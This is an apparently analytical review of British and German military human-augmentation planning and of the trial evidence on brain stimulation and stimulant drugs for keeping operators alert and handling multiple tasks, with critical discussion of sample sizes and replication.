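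The British and German planners acknowledge the familiar danger that a machine will hand a crisis to an operator who has not been paying attention. They also worry that software may filter information until only one choice looks rational, leaving the operator with the illusion of having decided.

The two documents overlap a good deal, and both cover measuring mental load. But the 2018 document treats the limits of human attention as something to design around, while the 2021 planners hope to raise them.

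### British and German policy since 2021

The planners expected each participating country to build its own augmentation policy on their results. The British government has at least remained interested in the idea. Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* (2025) reports that the government's 2023 Defence Command Paper refers to augmentation as a way to transform the armed forces. Drone Wars UK's *Cyborg Dawn?* (2023) reports that the Ministry of Defence's Defence Technology Framework lists human-machine interfaces and brain stimulation through the scalp among its areas of interest. The defence laboratory projects described in *Cyborg Dawn?* are more modest, and include work on customised nutrition, gut bacteria and augmented reality.

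In 2024 DCDC returned to teaming in five short notes on the future of command and control, intended to introduce a joint concept note due late that year. The fourth, a UK Government paper on decision-making by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, repeats the 2021 premise that the speed and quantity of data exceed what people can handle. Walker and Smeddle would have machines analyse the data while people use experience and intuition to deal with uncertainty. They place decisions on a scale from wholly human to wholly automatic, depending on factors such as time, risk, law and trust.

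Walker and Smeddle also point out that the person overseeing a machine needs to know how it reached its answer, but even the scientists who build neural networks often cannot explain the networks' outputs. An augmented operator might read the recommendation sooner and still have no way to tell whether it was sound.

Germany has since adopted its first Bundeswehr Military Strategy and a plan for the armed forces based on it. The chief of defence approved both in April 2026, and the German Ministry of Defence's *The overall concept of military defence* (2026) is the public version. Unlike the 2021 study, these documents have official authority.

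### Do operators need to be faster?

The planners' argument is weakest where it moves from needing people to needing faster people. They make a good case that people are slow, and a reasonable one that armed forces will still want human judgement. Armed forces would therefore need a way to apply that judgement in time. Augmenting the operator is one option, but the planners say little about why it would be better than the others.

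Petrov is an awkward example for the planners. He needed a reason to distrust the computer and the confidence to act on that reason, rather than the speed to outpace it, so a drug that sharpened his reactions would not have given him what he needed.

Their missile example is no more helpful, because the missile travels at a mile per second, nearly twice the speed of the one in the earlier illustration. At that speed, the ship's radar and computer would use up all the available time before any operator, augmented or not, could begin to respond. The crew would need earlier warning, faster machines or permission to let the ship fire automatically.

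The planners' worry about overload is better founded, since a small increase in speed can let an operator who is only just falling behind keep up. But augmentation would have to provide that increase without worsening the operator's judgement, and do so more cheaply or reliably than adding a second operator or assigning fewer drones. The planners compare sophisticated augmentation with sleep and nutrition, but not with these alternatives.

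The planners define augmentation so broadly that it includes even night-vision goggles, which makes their conclusion that it will be needed look safer than it is. They also discuss augmented-reality displays, which lay information over the wearer's view. If a clearer display counts as augmentation, hardly anyone would deny that operators need it, and the 2018 note would hardly dispute it either. But a general case for combining people with machines does not establish whether operators will need drugs, brain stimulation or implants.

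### The critics and the planners' own caveats

The campaign group Drone Wars UK objected to the study on moral grounds soon after it appeared. Its *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation* criticises the description of people as the "weakest link" in war and calls the idea of removing human weakness to make forces more lethal "simply appalling". The group argues that putting a computer interface in a drone pilot's brain is quite different from giving a soldier night-vision goggles, and that remote warfare is already eroding hesitation and empathy.

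The group's criticism is partly unfair to the planners. They call people central to war in the same sentence as they call them its weakest link, they warn that altering soldiers' emotions could suppress compassion, and their hero is a man who refused to believe that an attack was happening. But the group has a point about the planners' impatience with ethical debate. It quotes their statement that defence cannot wait for ethics to change before "engaging with" augmentation. In their summary of the same chapter, the planners replace "engaging with" with the stronger word "exploiting".

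Ruppert and Bork-Hüffer (2025), in *Embodied digital warfare*, use a recent German–British defence strategy as their example of a growing arms race aimed at the human body. They think debates about autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have often neglected this arms race.

The Wavell Room critique is more practical. Kirsty Milne and Neil Eisenstein, both orthopaedic surgeons in the British Army, reviewed the research and found a major gulf between the planners' vision and reality. Only exoskeletons and remote body sensors were at an advanced stage, and they found almost no human research on implants or genetic modification for this purpose. Even with the sensors, researchers are still discovering what they can measure and do not yet know which measurements they should take. Milne and Eisenstein were writing about injury and illness, but anyone hoping to monitor an operator's mental load would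 also have to work out what to measure.

They also ask why armed forces should augment people at all. They argue that uncrewed systems achieve the same military effect at a cost many orders of magnitude lower, although they give no figures. Their review was mainly about physical performance, so it provides little evidence on whether a drug or brain stimulation can help someone at a screen. They allow that cognitive augmentation might matter more strategically than physical augmentation.

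The planners had already conceded some of this. They named lack of understanding of the human body as the main bottleneck, admitted that people tend to exaggerate what augmentation can do, and said they had deliberately weighted their defence chapter towards the opportunities of augmentation. They disagree with the surgeons mainly about what to do in the meantime. The planners think a "wait and see" approach gives adversaries the initiative. Milne and Eisenstein want the armed forces to decide what they need, consider every way of achieving it, and only then decide which augmentation research to fund.

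## Can electrical brain stimulation keep an operator alert?

The case for stimulating an operator's brain is strongest for long, quiet watches that end with a sudden need to act. In three small US Air Force trials, published in 2014 and 2015, a weak current through the scalp appeared to help people stay attentive. Most later trials have shown no reliable benefit, although few tested watchkeeping directly.

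### How tDCS works

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) needs little more than a battery-powered stimulator and two electrodes, often sponges soaked in salt water. A researcher puts one electrode on the scalp over the brain area being targeted and the other elsewhere on the head or on the upper arm. The stimulator passes a current of one or two milliamperes between them, roughly a thousandth of what a phone charger supplies, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. Much of the current stays in the skin and the fluid around the brain, but some reaches the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

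To improve attention, researchers usually aim at the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the upper forehead, which helps people stay on task. Some aim instead at the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, which helps direct attention.

A current this weak cannot make a neuron fire. Nelson, McKinley and colleagues (2015), in *Augmenting Visual Search Performance with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, explain that the anode, the positive electrode, slightly reduces the voltage across the membranes of neurons beneath it, so they fire more readily. Placing the cathode, the negative electrode, over the same spot should have the opposite effect. It does over the motor cortex, which controls movement, but over other areas it rarely affects thinking in the opposite way to the anode.

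The current makes the skin tingle and itch, so participants could tell when they were getting the real treatment. Researchers therefore compare it with sham stimulation, a brief current that feels the same and serves as the placebo. In the 2015 trial, the device raised the sham current to two milliamperes over 15 seconds, held it there for 30 seconds and lowered it over another 15. People who get the full half hour of real stimulation usually stop noticing the tingling after a while, so the two should be hard to tell apart.

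When neurons fire more readily, they alter the activity of networks across the brain. That may or may not change an operator's attention, and a change in attention may or may not help the operator spot a faint mark on a screen. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (Van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025), a review by Australian, British and American defence researchers, concludes that this gap between neurons and behaviour makes the effect on behaviour difficult or impossible to predict, including whether performance will get better or worse.

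### The clock test

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. He built a test from a blank dial with a pointer that moves round it in equal steps. Now and then the pointer jumps two steps, and the person watching has to press a key. Almost anyone can do this for a few minutes, but then people begin to miss the double jumps, which is the simplest form of the vigilance decrement. Researchers still use computer versions of this test, known as the Mackworth Clock Test.

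Psychologists have two main explanations for the decline. People may become bored and drowsy, or sustained watching may use up some mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. False alarms help to separate the two. Greater arousal alone tends to make people press the key more often, so they catch more real signals but also report more that aren't there. If people catch more signals without extra false alarms, they have become better at telling signals apart from everything else.

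The difference matters a great deal in air defence, where a false alarm can kill a friendly crew.

### Three Air Force trials

Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)*, had 19 people monitor a simulated air traffic display for 40 minutes. Each received current over the prefrontal cortex either early or late in the session. With sham stimulation, people detected fewer targets and reacted more slowly as time passed, and blood flow to the brain slowed. With real current, they detected more targets, a statistically significant difference, and blood flow slowed less. Ten minutes of stimulation kept performance steady for at least another 20 minutes, with no statistically significant change in false alarms. The current helped about equally in either direction, which fits poorly with the idea that one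 electrode excites neurons and the other quiets them.

*A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine* (McIntire, McKinley and colleagues, 2014) reports the next trial, in which 30 people stayed awake for 30 hours in three groups of ten. One group received two milliamperes over the prefrontal cortex for 30 minutes and chewed placebo gum. Another had sham stimulation and caffeine gum, and the third had sham stimulation and placebo gum. Participants got the gum at 3.15 a.m. and the stimulation began at 4 a.m. On half-hour clock tests at 4 and 8 a.m., the stimulated group did better than both of the others, and it also felt less tired and drowsy. Caffeine worked about as well as the current on a reaction-time test and on the speed of short-term memory.

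At a conference, McKinley described results that appear to come from this trial. According to a press report carried by the Oxford Martin School, the stimulated group scored around 60 percent on the vigilance test at 8 am, while people given caffeine or sham stimulation scored 30 percent. Each half-hour test contained only 12 signals, so the stimulated people caught about seven on average and the others three or four.

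When the team later reanalysed the data, they found no significant difference in how quickly the three groups' performance declined within each half-hour test. Stimulated people started each test at a higher level, then declined at a similar rate to the others. The stimulation seems to have offset some of the effects of sleep loss without stopping the vigilance decrement. This is optimisation in the British and German planners' terms, because it restores a tired operator towards normal.

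The 2015 trial went back to rested people. Nelson and colleagues recruited 12 service members, one of whom withdrew, and tested each of them on three days, with the anode over the target area, with the cathode there, and with sham stimulation. The task was to find a red circle among 80 blue circles and 80 red squares. Each picture stayed up for seven seconds and a quarter of them contained the circle, so a half-hour session had around 50 targets. The dose was again two milliamperes for 30 minutes, this time over the left frontal eye field, an area involved in directing the eyes. These are the average accuracies:

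| Minutes into the task | Sham | Anode over target area | Cathode over target area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| 10–20 | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| 20–30 | 77% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle ten minutes, people were nine percentage points more accurate with anodal stimulation than with sham stimulation. This was the only one of nine comparisons between conditions to reach significance, and most of the gain had disappeared by the last ten minutes. Averaged over the half hour, the type of stimulation made no significant difference to accuracy. Reaction times did not change either.

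Nelson and colleagues put more weight on the decline over time. Accuracy fell significantly during the sham sessions but not with either direction of current, so they concluded that tDCS had prevented the vigilance decrement. The difference is partly due to starting scores, which happened to be four points higher in the sham sessions than in the anode sessions and so had further to fall. Final scores were within three points of each other. The researchers acknowledged the problem and recommended that future trials measure each person's performance before switching on the current. In their abstract, they also credit both directions of current with a significant gain in accuracy, but the cathode sessions never differed significantly from sham.

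The three trials gave good reason to run larger ones. They came from one group of researchers, none had more than 30 participants, and the benefit took a different form in each.

### What later trials found

The wider literature looked encouraging for a few years. A 2019 review by Feltman and colleagues, which van der Groen and colleagues set out to update, covered 34 articles from 2008 to 2018 on controlled experiments with healthy people of military age. In 26 of them, the experimenters reported some benefit from tDCS. This standard was easy to meet, since an experiment could measure several abilities, improve one slightly and still count as a success. The benefits were spread across learning, memory, creativity and other functions, and only eight concerned perception and attention.

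For the update, van der Groen and colleagues searched three databases and followed up citations to find experiments from 2019 to 2024 that used military personnel or military tasks. They found 11. Eight used tDCS, one used an alternating current, and two stimulated the vagus nerve through the skin of the neck or ear. Experiments that compared separate groups had between 8 and 37 people in each group. Three assessors judged the risk of bias to be low in four experiments and high in two, and had some concerns about the other five.

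The reviewers found mixed results overall and no reliable effect on vigilance, but the vigilance finding rests on limited evidence. Four of the experiments used the clock test. Two of these scanned participants' brains during the test but didn't report how many signals participants caught, and a third tested vagus nerve stimulation. That leaves one tDCS experiment, by Dai and colleagues (2022), with 29 participants from an air force medical university. According to van der Groen and colleagues, half an hour of stimulation before the test changed the brain's electrical response during it but had no effect on performance.

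One experiment did report a benefit for vigilance in twelve Iranian military aviators, who did better on a sustained-attention test and a visual search test after stimulation of the right prefrontal cortex. It was one of the two experiments the assessors rated at high risk of bias.

The larger military trials tested whether stimulation helps people search for targets. Blacker and colleagues (2020) trained 74 people to find objects in radar images of the ground. Half learned to recognise the objects, and half learned to scan the image in a set pattern. During the three training sessions, some people in each half received a two-milliampere current over the right parietal cortex, and the rest received sham stimulation. People improved with both kinds of training, but the current did not improve their performance further.

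Willmot and colleagues (2023) had Australian soldiers look for threats in military scenes. They stimulated the right inferior frontal gyrus, near the temple, in one group and the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, in another. Neither group did significantly better than a third group given sham stimulation, although earlier experiments with civilians had found a benefit. Van der Groen and colleagues give the sample size as 74 in their text and 98 in their table, where the group sizes of 33, 34 and 31 support the higher figure.

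These two trials are good evidence against stimulation having a large benefit for searching. They provide little evidence about its effect in the third hour of a quiet watch, because the participants were actively searching the whole time.

A flight simulator comes closer to an operator's real work. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation and aviator performance during simulated flight*, Feltman and Kelley (2024) had 22 US Army helicopter pilots fly two deliberately uneventful 90-minute routes in a Black Hawk simulator, one with real stimulation and one with sham. Ten pilots received 20 minutes of current before the flight. The other 12 received ten minutes half an hour into the flight and ten more at the one-hour mark. At the end of each flight, the pilots had to replan their landing when visibility suddenly worsened.

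Pilots stimulated during the flight kept closer to the correct descent path on that last approach than they did with sham stimulation. The stimulation made no significant difference to how well they held altitude, heading or speed, or to how well they stayed lined up with the runway on the approach. Stimulation before the flight was no better than sham stimulation. Stimulation also did not help with the task most like watchkeeping, in which the pilots watched two squares on a tablet and touched one whenever its colour changed.

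Feltman and Kelley suggest that the current helped pilots find spare mental capacity when the emergency arrived. That would be valuable if true, because a sudden demand after a long lull caught the Patriot crews unprepared. But the result comes from one measure in a group of 12, and the researchers running the sessions knew which treatment each pilot was getting.

The same Army laboratory ran a more tightly controlled trial with 27 soldiers, in which neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which type of stimulation was being given. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Limitations Associated with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation for Enhancement*, a reprint of a 2024 article. The soldiers watched a stream of digits for about seven minutes and reported every even-odd-even sequence. Stimulation had an effect only when the digits came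 quickly. Men then reacted about 12 milliseconds faster with the anode over the left prefrontal cortex than with sham stimulation. Women did not react faster, but they distinguished targets better with the cathode there than with the anode. The researchers had made no prediction about sex differences. They also used a statistical threshold that allows a false discovery rate of 25 percent, so some of their positive results are probably flukes.

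The finding on lost sleep has not held up well either. US Army sleep researchers gave nine people four ten-minute doses of prefrontal tDCS over two nights of sleep deprivation and gave eight others sham stimulation. The stimulated group reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention, even after two nights of recovery sleep. The researchers advised against using tDCS to boost performance in people who have to stay awake. Their study used shorter doses and a different test from the caffeine trial, and with 17 participants it is no more conclusive. But with results this contradictory, an air force can hardly rely on tDCS to keep sleep-deprived operators alert.

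Among civilians, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the broader research, lists many experiments in which tDCS did not help people detect rare signals and several in which it did. Recent work has examined whether the difference depends on how hard the task is. In *Cognitive load-dependent effects of HD-tDCS on the executive vigilance decrement*, Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 180 volunteers who had done one, two or three tasks at once and had received either sham stimulation or a more focused form of tDCS over the right parietal cortex. In the original analysis, the current reduced the vigilance decrement for people doing three tasks. It made no significant difference for people doing one or two, though those doing one seemed, if anything, to get slightly worse.

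In the reanalysis, the researchers looked for the reason in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The current appeared to make the cortex more excitable, which was associated with a smaller decline in busy people and a larger one in people with little to do. The link is tentative because it was significant only when the researchers tested for an effect in the direction they had predicted. If it holds, tDCS would help busy operators but have no effect on bored ones, or slightly harm them, so it would not help a missile crew through its idle hours.

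### Why the early results may not have lasted

Small samples are the most convincing explanation. With ten people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which would be enormous for a treatment like this. A trial that small will usually miss a modest benefit, and chance has probably exaggerated any benefit it does find. With 36 people per group, roughly what Blacker and colleagues had, the detectable effect falls to about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Van der Groen and colleagues also think the larger samples most simply explain why the search benefits disappeared. But even the larger trials could have missed a small benefit, and nobody has repeated the Air Force watchkeeping trials with the same task, the same dose and several times as many people.

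Faulty blinding could also have produced false positives, because participants who can feel that the current is real may try harder. That might explain why an early trial succeeded, but not why a later one failed. After the trial by Duffy and colleagues, five soldiers reported tingling with each direction of real current and one reported it with the sham, but only 12 of the 27 correctly recognised the sham session. In the helicopter trial, about half the pilots thought the sham was real, and only about a third thought the real current was. Most people in these two trials could not tell the difference.

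Supporters of tDCS often point to differences in settings. The trials varied in the position and size of the electrodes, the strength and duration of the current, and whether it came before or during the task. Any of these might matter, but a null result can always be blamed on the wrong settings. Researchers are still working out the timing, and Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Modulatory Effect of tDCS Onset Timing in Alleviating Vigilance Decrement*, explored using brain rhythms to decide when to start the current. Van der Groen and colleagues describe an attempt by Santander and colleagues (2024) to find the best combination by feeding ten settings from published experiments into a statistical model. The experiments differed so much that the model could not reliably identify one for vigilance or for any of the four other abilities studied.

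The effect of the current also seems to depend on the thickness of a person's cortex, their personality and their existing skill. In another trial, published in 2024, Willmot and colleagues found that the same person often responds differently from one session to the next. If an air force tested its operators in order to stimulate only those who benefited, the results might therefore reveal little about how they would respond on a later watch.

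The last explanation is that trained soldiers are already close to their limit. An experiment cited by van der Groen and colleagues gives this some support, because tDCS improved the improvising of novice jazz players and harmed that of experts. The explanation makes sense for a soldier who already searches a scene very well, but less sense for a watchkeeper whose detection rate is dropping, because that person has plenty of room to recover. If it is correct, planners still have a problem, since the operators they want to augment are trained.

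To show that tDCS enhances people rather than only optimising their performance, researchers would need to establish the best each person can do when rested, motivated and well trained, and then show that stimulation takes them further. Van der Groen and colleagues point out that outperforming a sham group does not show this. So even if the Air Force results had held up, they would mainly have shown that tDCS can keep operators nearer to their normal best.

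### Side effects and repeated use

A single session is usually harmless. An early review of side effects, cited by van der Groen and colleagues, found itching in 39 percent of people given tDCS and 33 percent of those given sham stimulation. Headaches were slightly more common with the sham. More serious problems, such as skin lesions and episodes of mania, are rare, and the mania occurs mainly in patients with depression. One participant in the newer military experiments had a skin lesion, which healed within a week. The record from those experiments is probably incomplete, because eight of the 11 did not report side effects.

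Mental side effects are harder to measure. Improving one ability could weaken another. Duffy and colleagues found that participants scored higher for risk-taking on one test after stimulation, which matters more for judgement than for alertness.

Much less is known about regular use. In clinical trials, depressed patients have had 21 half-hour sessions at two milliamperes. They had more redness and burning sensations than patients given sham stimulation, but no more side effects overall. Laboratory studies of healthy people typically involve three to five sessions. An operator who used tDCS every working day would pass 100 sessions in about five months, and researchers have little idea what that would do to a healthy brain. Even over three sessions, the effects on brain activity vary unpredictably.

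Pilots are fairly open to the idea. In Feltman and Kelley's survey, 46 percent said they would use tDCS if the military offered it, 41 percent were undecided and 13 percent said no. The respondents had already volunteered for a tDCS trial. Feltman and Kelley consider stimulation in a real cockpit impractical with current equipment and suggest drone operators and air traffic controllers as more realistic users. Electrodes would be easier to manage at their desks, though a supervisor could also give them a break or coffee instead.

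## Can brain stimulation help an operator handle several tasks at once?

A drone supervisor can be wide awake and still fall behind when several aircraft need decisions at once. Keeping up takes higher throughput, meaning more information handled correctly per second. In 2016 a US Air Force laboratory reported that transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) raised throughput, by an amount later cited as 30 percent. The study compared ten people who received the current with ten who did not.

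### Four tasks on one screen

NASA developed the Multi-Attribute Task Battery to study people doing several jobs at once, and the US Air Force has its own version. It shows four tasks on one screen, and all of them run at the same time:

- Two lights and four dials have a normal state, and the person presses a key whenever one of them leaves it.
- A recorded voice asks for a radio channel and frequency, which the person sets with the arrow keys.
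- A cursor drifts about, and the person uses a joystick to keep it inside a circle.
- Fluid flows continuously through a tank, and the person switches reservoirs on and off to keep the level between two lines.

The software measures the load in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A mathematical model converts the events on the screen into an input rate, and the person's correct responses into an output rate. The output rate rises with the load until it levels off at the most the person can handle, which is their throughput capacity.

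### The 2016 trial

Nelson, McKinley and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity*, recruited 20 people from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base who had never used the battery. Everyone did a full practice run without stimulation. The next day, ten of them did the task with two milliamperes over the left prefrontal cortex for 30 minutes, and the other ten had 30 seconds of sham stimulation. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting which. The task lasted 36 minutes, and every four minutes the load went up by 0.2 bits per second, from 0.6 to 2.2. These are the average outputs at six of the nine loads:

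| Load (bits per second) | Output with sham | Output with stimulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 26% |
| 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 27% |
| 1.8 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 26% |
| 2.0 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 24% |
| 2.2 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 24% |

Output levelled off near 1.0 bit per second with sham stimulation and near 1.3 with real current. *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface* repeats the 30 percent increase calculated from these rounded figures, but the unrounded averages give an increase of 24 percent.

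The difference was statistically significant at every load and very large, at 1.4 to 2.8 standard deviations. The first row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the current raised capacity. At 0.6 bits per second, people should have been well below their limit, yet the stimulated group handled 89 percent of the information correctly and the sham group only 76 percent. Nelson and colleagues infer that the current works within four minutes, but the stimulated group may have happened to include better multitaskers. A comparison of the two groups on the practice run could have helped to settle this, but the researchers do not report one.

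The gain was also uneven across tasks. At a load of 2.0 bits per second, about half of it came from the lights and dials task, the only one with a significant difference at that load. Most of the rest came from the radio task. Radio scores varied more than three times as much in the sham group as in the stimulated group, so a few people who did poorly may have pulled the sham average down. The stimulated group did better on the fluid task at the six lowest loads and on the joystick task at the two lowest. The researchers made 45 comparisons between the groups at particular loads, across the whole battery and its four parts, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They call their results exploratory.

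Throughput reflects a skill that supervisors need. People score higher if they keep all four tasks going and lower if they become absorbed in one, as the operators in the British trials did when they had to fly a drone through difficult terrain. But every event in the battery has one right answer, and all four tasks count equally. In combat, missing an airliner on a target list would matter more than handling any number of fuel warnings on time. Doubting a recommendation doesn't raise the score either, so an operator's throughput could rise while their judgement stayed the same or got worse.

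### Attempts to repeat the result

The same laboratory published a follow-up in 2019 that used the same task, current and electrode position, but only eight people per group. Throughput was again higher with stimulation. *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance* (Nadler, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that people again improved on the lights and dials task and the fluid task, and that eye tracking showed stimulated people fixed their gaze on those two tasks less often. Van der Groen and colleagues consider the sample too small for a reliable result.

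Nadler and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2025 and found only these two trials of tDCS for multitasking in a military setting. They did not count a third trial from the same laboratory, which tested sleep-deprived people. *Cervical transcutaneous vagal nerve stimulation (ctVNS) improves human cognitive performance* (McIntire, McKinley and colleagues, 2021) mentions that tDCS did not help those people on the battery.

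Research on civilians is larger but no more consistent. In one study, people who received a weaker current while training on a version of the NASA battery over several sessions improved more than a sham group on the lights and dials and on the joystick task, but the benefit carried over only slightly to a different test. Another study used Warship Commander, a naval game in which players monitor and identify targets. Stimulating the left prefrontal cortex at two milliamperes, as in the Air Force trials, made no difference. People who were already good at the game did not benefit from any version of stimulation tested.

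In *Neuroergonomics of Skill Acquisition*, Parasuraman, Greenwood and colleagues had 100 students learn Space Fortress, a game that involves flying a ship, shooting and dealing with mines. They compared four electrode positions with sham stimulation on four sub-scores. Four of the 16 comparisons favoured stimulation, and the sub-score that improved depended on the electrode's position. Different brain areas may support different parts of the game. This would make the method hard to use, because an operator's job has many parts that change during a mission.

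Wards, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2024) ran the most carefully planned experiment, reported in *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*. They calculated the sample size they needed, registered their design in advance and analysed 178 people in five groups. Four groups trained for four days on responding to a coloured circle and a tone at the same time, with real or sham current. Stimulation did not improve performance on the trained task more than sham did. One milliampere made people faster on a visual search task they had not practised, and the benefit was still there a month later. Two milliamperes, the Air Force dose, did not reliably produce this kind of benefit.

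The improvement in search has some earlier support. *Anodal tDCS applied during multitasking training leads to transferable performance gains* reports that current during training improved performance on an unpractised search task and on a version of the multitasking test with new rules. So stimulation may help people learn something general, which would be useful in a training school but would not give an operator extra capacity during a mission.

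Nadler and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in all. They are cautiously optimistic that stimulating the left prefrontal cortex can help people do two things at once, but conclude that the evidence is too weak for armed forces to adopt the method widely.

### Alternating current

Some researchers try to strengthen the brain's own rhythms with a current that reverses direction at a steady rate. In *Enhancement of multitasking performance and neural oscillations by transcranial alternating current stimulation*, 38 people played a driving game in which they also had to respond to targets. After stimulation, the treated group did better at the combined task than an active control group by 0.96 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 1.63), so the true effect could be small or very large. This is better evidence than the 2016 trial because the two groups had not differed significantly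 beforehand and the analysis adjusted for their starting scores.

Van der Groen and colleagues found only one military experiment with alternating current, and it did not test multitasking. When Brunyé, Hussey and colleagues wrote *Modulating Applied Task Performance via Transcranial Electrical Stimulation* (2019), no study had directly tested the effect of a third method, random-noise stimulation, on multitasking.

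### Stimulating the vagus nerve

The vagus nerve connects the brainstem with the heart and other organs. Its signals to the brain reach the locus coeruleus, a small region that supplies the brain with noradrenaline and helps keep a person awake and attentive. An operator can stimulate the nerve by holding a device against the neck for a few minutes, which is more practical than wearing electrodes on the scalp for half an hour.

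McIntire and colleagues kept 40 active-duty personnel awake for 34 hours. At 7 p.m., half of them received a total of eight minutes of real stimulation, and the others used a sham device that clicked and vibrated but delivered no current. Everyone did the Air Force battery for 20 minutes every three hours. By 7 a.m., after 24 hours awake, throughput had fallen from baseline by 5 percent in the stimulated group and 15 percent in the sham group. The stimulated group also did better on a reaction-time test, but not on the clock test or a memory test.

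This trial was twice the size of the 2016 one. The researchers also checked that the groups started at the same level and corrected for the number of sessions they compared. But the participants were exhausted, so the result counts as optimisation and is no evidence that a rested pilot could handle more drones.

*Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance* (Bottenheft, Fonken and colleagues, 2025), a later Dutch study, did not find the benefit. It tested 34 soldiers from special operations and support units through a night without sleep. Stimulation made no difference to their vigilance, their ability to stop a response, or their scores on a multitasking test that combined memory, arithmetic, watching a gauge and listening for tones. It also made no difference in a virtual-reality battle, but the lost sleep had no measurable effect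 on those scores, so there was little for stimulation to restore.

The Dutch soldiers had half as much stimulation as the Americans, at a device setting about 50 percent higher. Bottenheft and colleagues suspect that the stimulation was too short or too strong. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance* (Passi, Närväinen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on 48 Finnish conscripts in which stronger stimulation went with faster reactions at five and seven in the morning. That result fits poorly with the idea that the Dutch stimulation was too strong, but the Finnish team stimulated the ear and did not test multitasking. The evidence on multitasking is therefore one positive trial and one negative trial, which used different doses and tests.

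### What a 30 percent gain would buy

In the earlier example, a pilot has five drones that each need a decision every 30 seconds. If each decision takes six seconds, the pilot is exactly at the limit. If the 2016 result is real and carries over fully to this case, the 30 percent gain in throughput would let the pilot make 6.5 decisions in 30 seconds, enough for six drones.

The sixth drone would use up most of the gain. The queueing formula used earlier gives these average times from request to answer:

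| | Five drones | Six drones |
|---|---|---|
| No gain (6 seconds per decision) | Backlog keeps growing | Backlog keeps growing |
| 24% gain (4.8 seconds) | 25 seconds | about 2.5 minutes |
| 30% gain (4.6 seconds) | 20 seconds | 1 minute |

An air force would therefore get more control from the gain by keeping the number of drones at five. A slower pilot who needs eight seconds per decision would improve to about 6.2 seconds and still fall behind with five drones.

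Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the gain applies equally to every kind of work. In the 2016 trial, the clearest gain was in noticing that a light or dial had changed. A pilot would also have to work out what a drone has found and whether to attack it, which the battery does not test. Nadler and colleagues cite research suggesting that scores on the battery may predict how well people multitask in real military work. Even if they do, a treatment that raises someone's score may not make them better at the job.

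The participants were also beginners who had done one practice run. Trained pilots may have less room to improve, as the Warship Commander results suggest.

### What a convincing trial would need

Such a trial would need many more people. Nelson and colleagues chose ten per group because they expected a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, researchers need about 64 people per group, and for a difference of 0.3 they need about 175. Testing each person with both real and sham current would reduce the number of people needed, but people improve with practice, which complicates the comparison.

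A laboratory that had no part in the original work should run the trial, ideally over several weeks of normal shifts. The researchers should test all participants before stimulation begins and balance the groups on those scores. They should also register one main outcome in advance, so that they cannot pick the best of 45 comparisons afterwards. At the end, they should ask participants which treatment they think they had.

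A trial of stimulation should recruit qualified drone operators or pilots and give them a task close to their job. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a suitable one from a separate experiment on genes and training. People used up to six uncrewed vehicles to defend a zone against 50 or 62 attacking aircraft while following radio-style messages. Some neutral aircraft turned out to be hostile without warning, and players had to avoid hitting neutral or friendly ones. The trial could use a task like this and measure wrongful attacks as well as speed. It could also include a group that gets no current but supervises one drone fewer, since an air force could make that change instead.

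## Do drugs and stimulation improve judgement or only alertness?

An operator deciding whether a radar track is a missile or an airliner has to be awake, but also has to weigh the clues correctly and in time, know how far to trust the conclusion, and be neither too ready nor too reluctant to fire. A treatment can change one of these without changing the others. Trials of stimulation for watchkeeping mostly measured whether people noticed signals. Drug researchers have tested a wider range of abilities, and their results depend heavily on whether the participants had slept.

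### Stimulants in rested people

The drugs most often studied are modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or ADHD) and dextroamphetamine, a form of amphetamine. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in people who were not short of sleep. The effects are in standard deviations:

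| Drug | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Abilities that clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating information held in memory |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall, sustained attention, holding back a response |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

An effect of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and an effect of 0.21 to about the 58th. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine does not improve cognition, although its average effect was as large as methylphenidate's and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The real benefits of all three drugs may be smaller than the table shows, because 22 papers did not give usable figures and many of those reported no effect.

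The analysis covered eight abilities, but decision-making was not one of them. Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of methylphenidate and amphetamine. It found slightly better accuracy on tests of processing speed, but no improvement in planning or decision-making.

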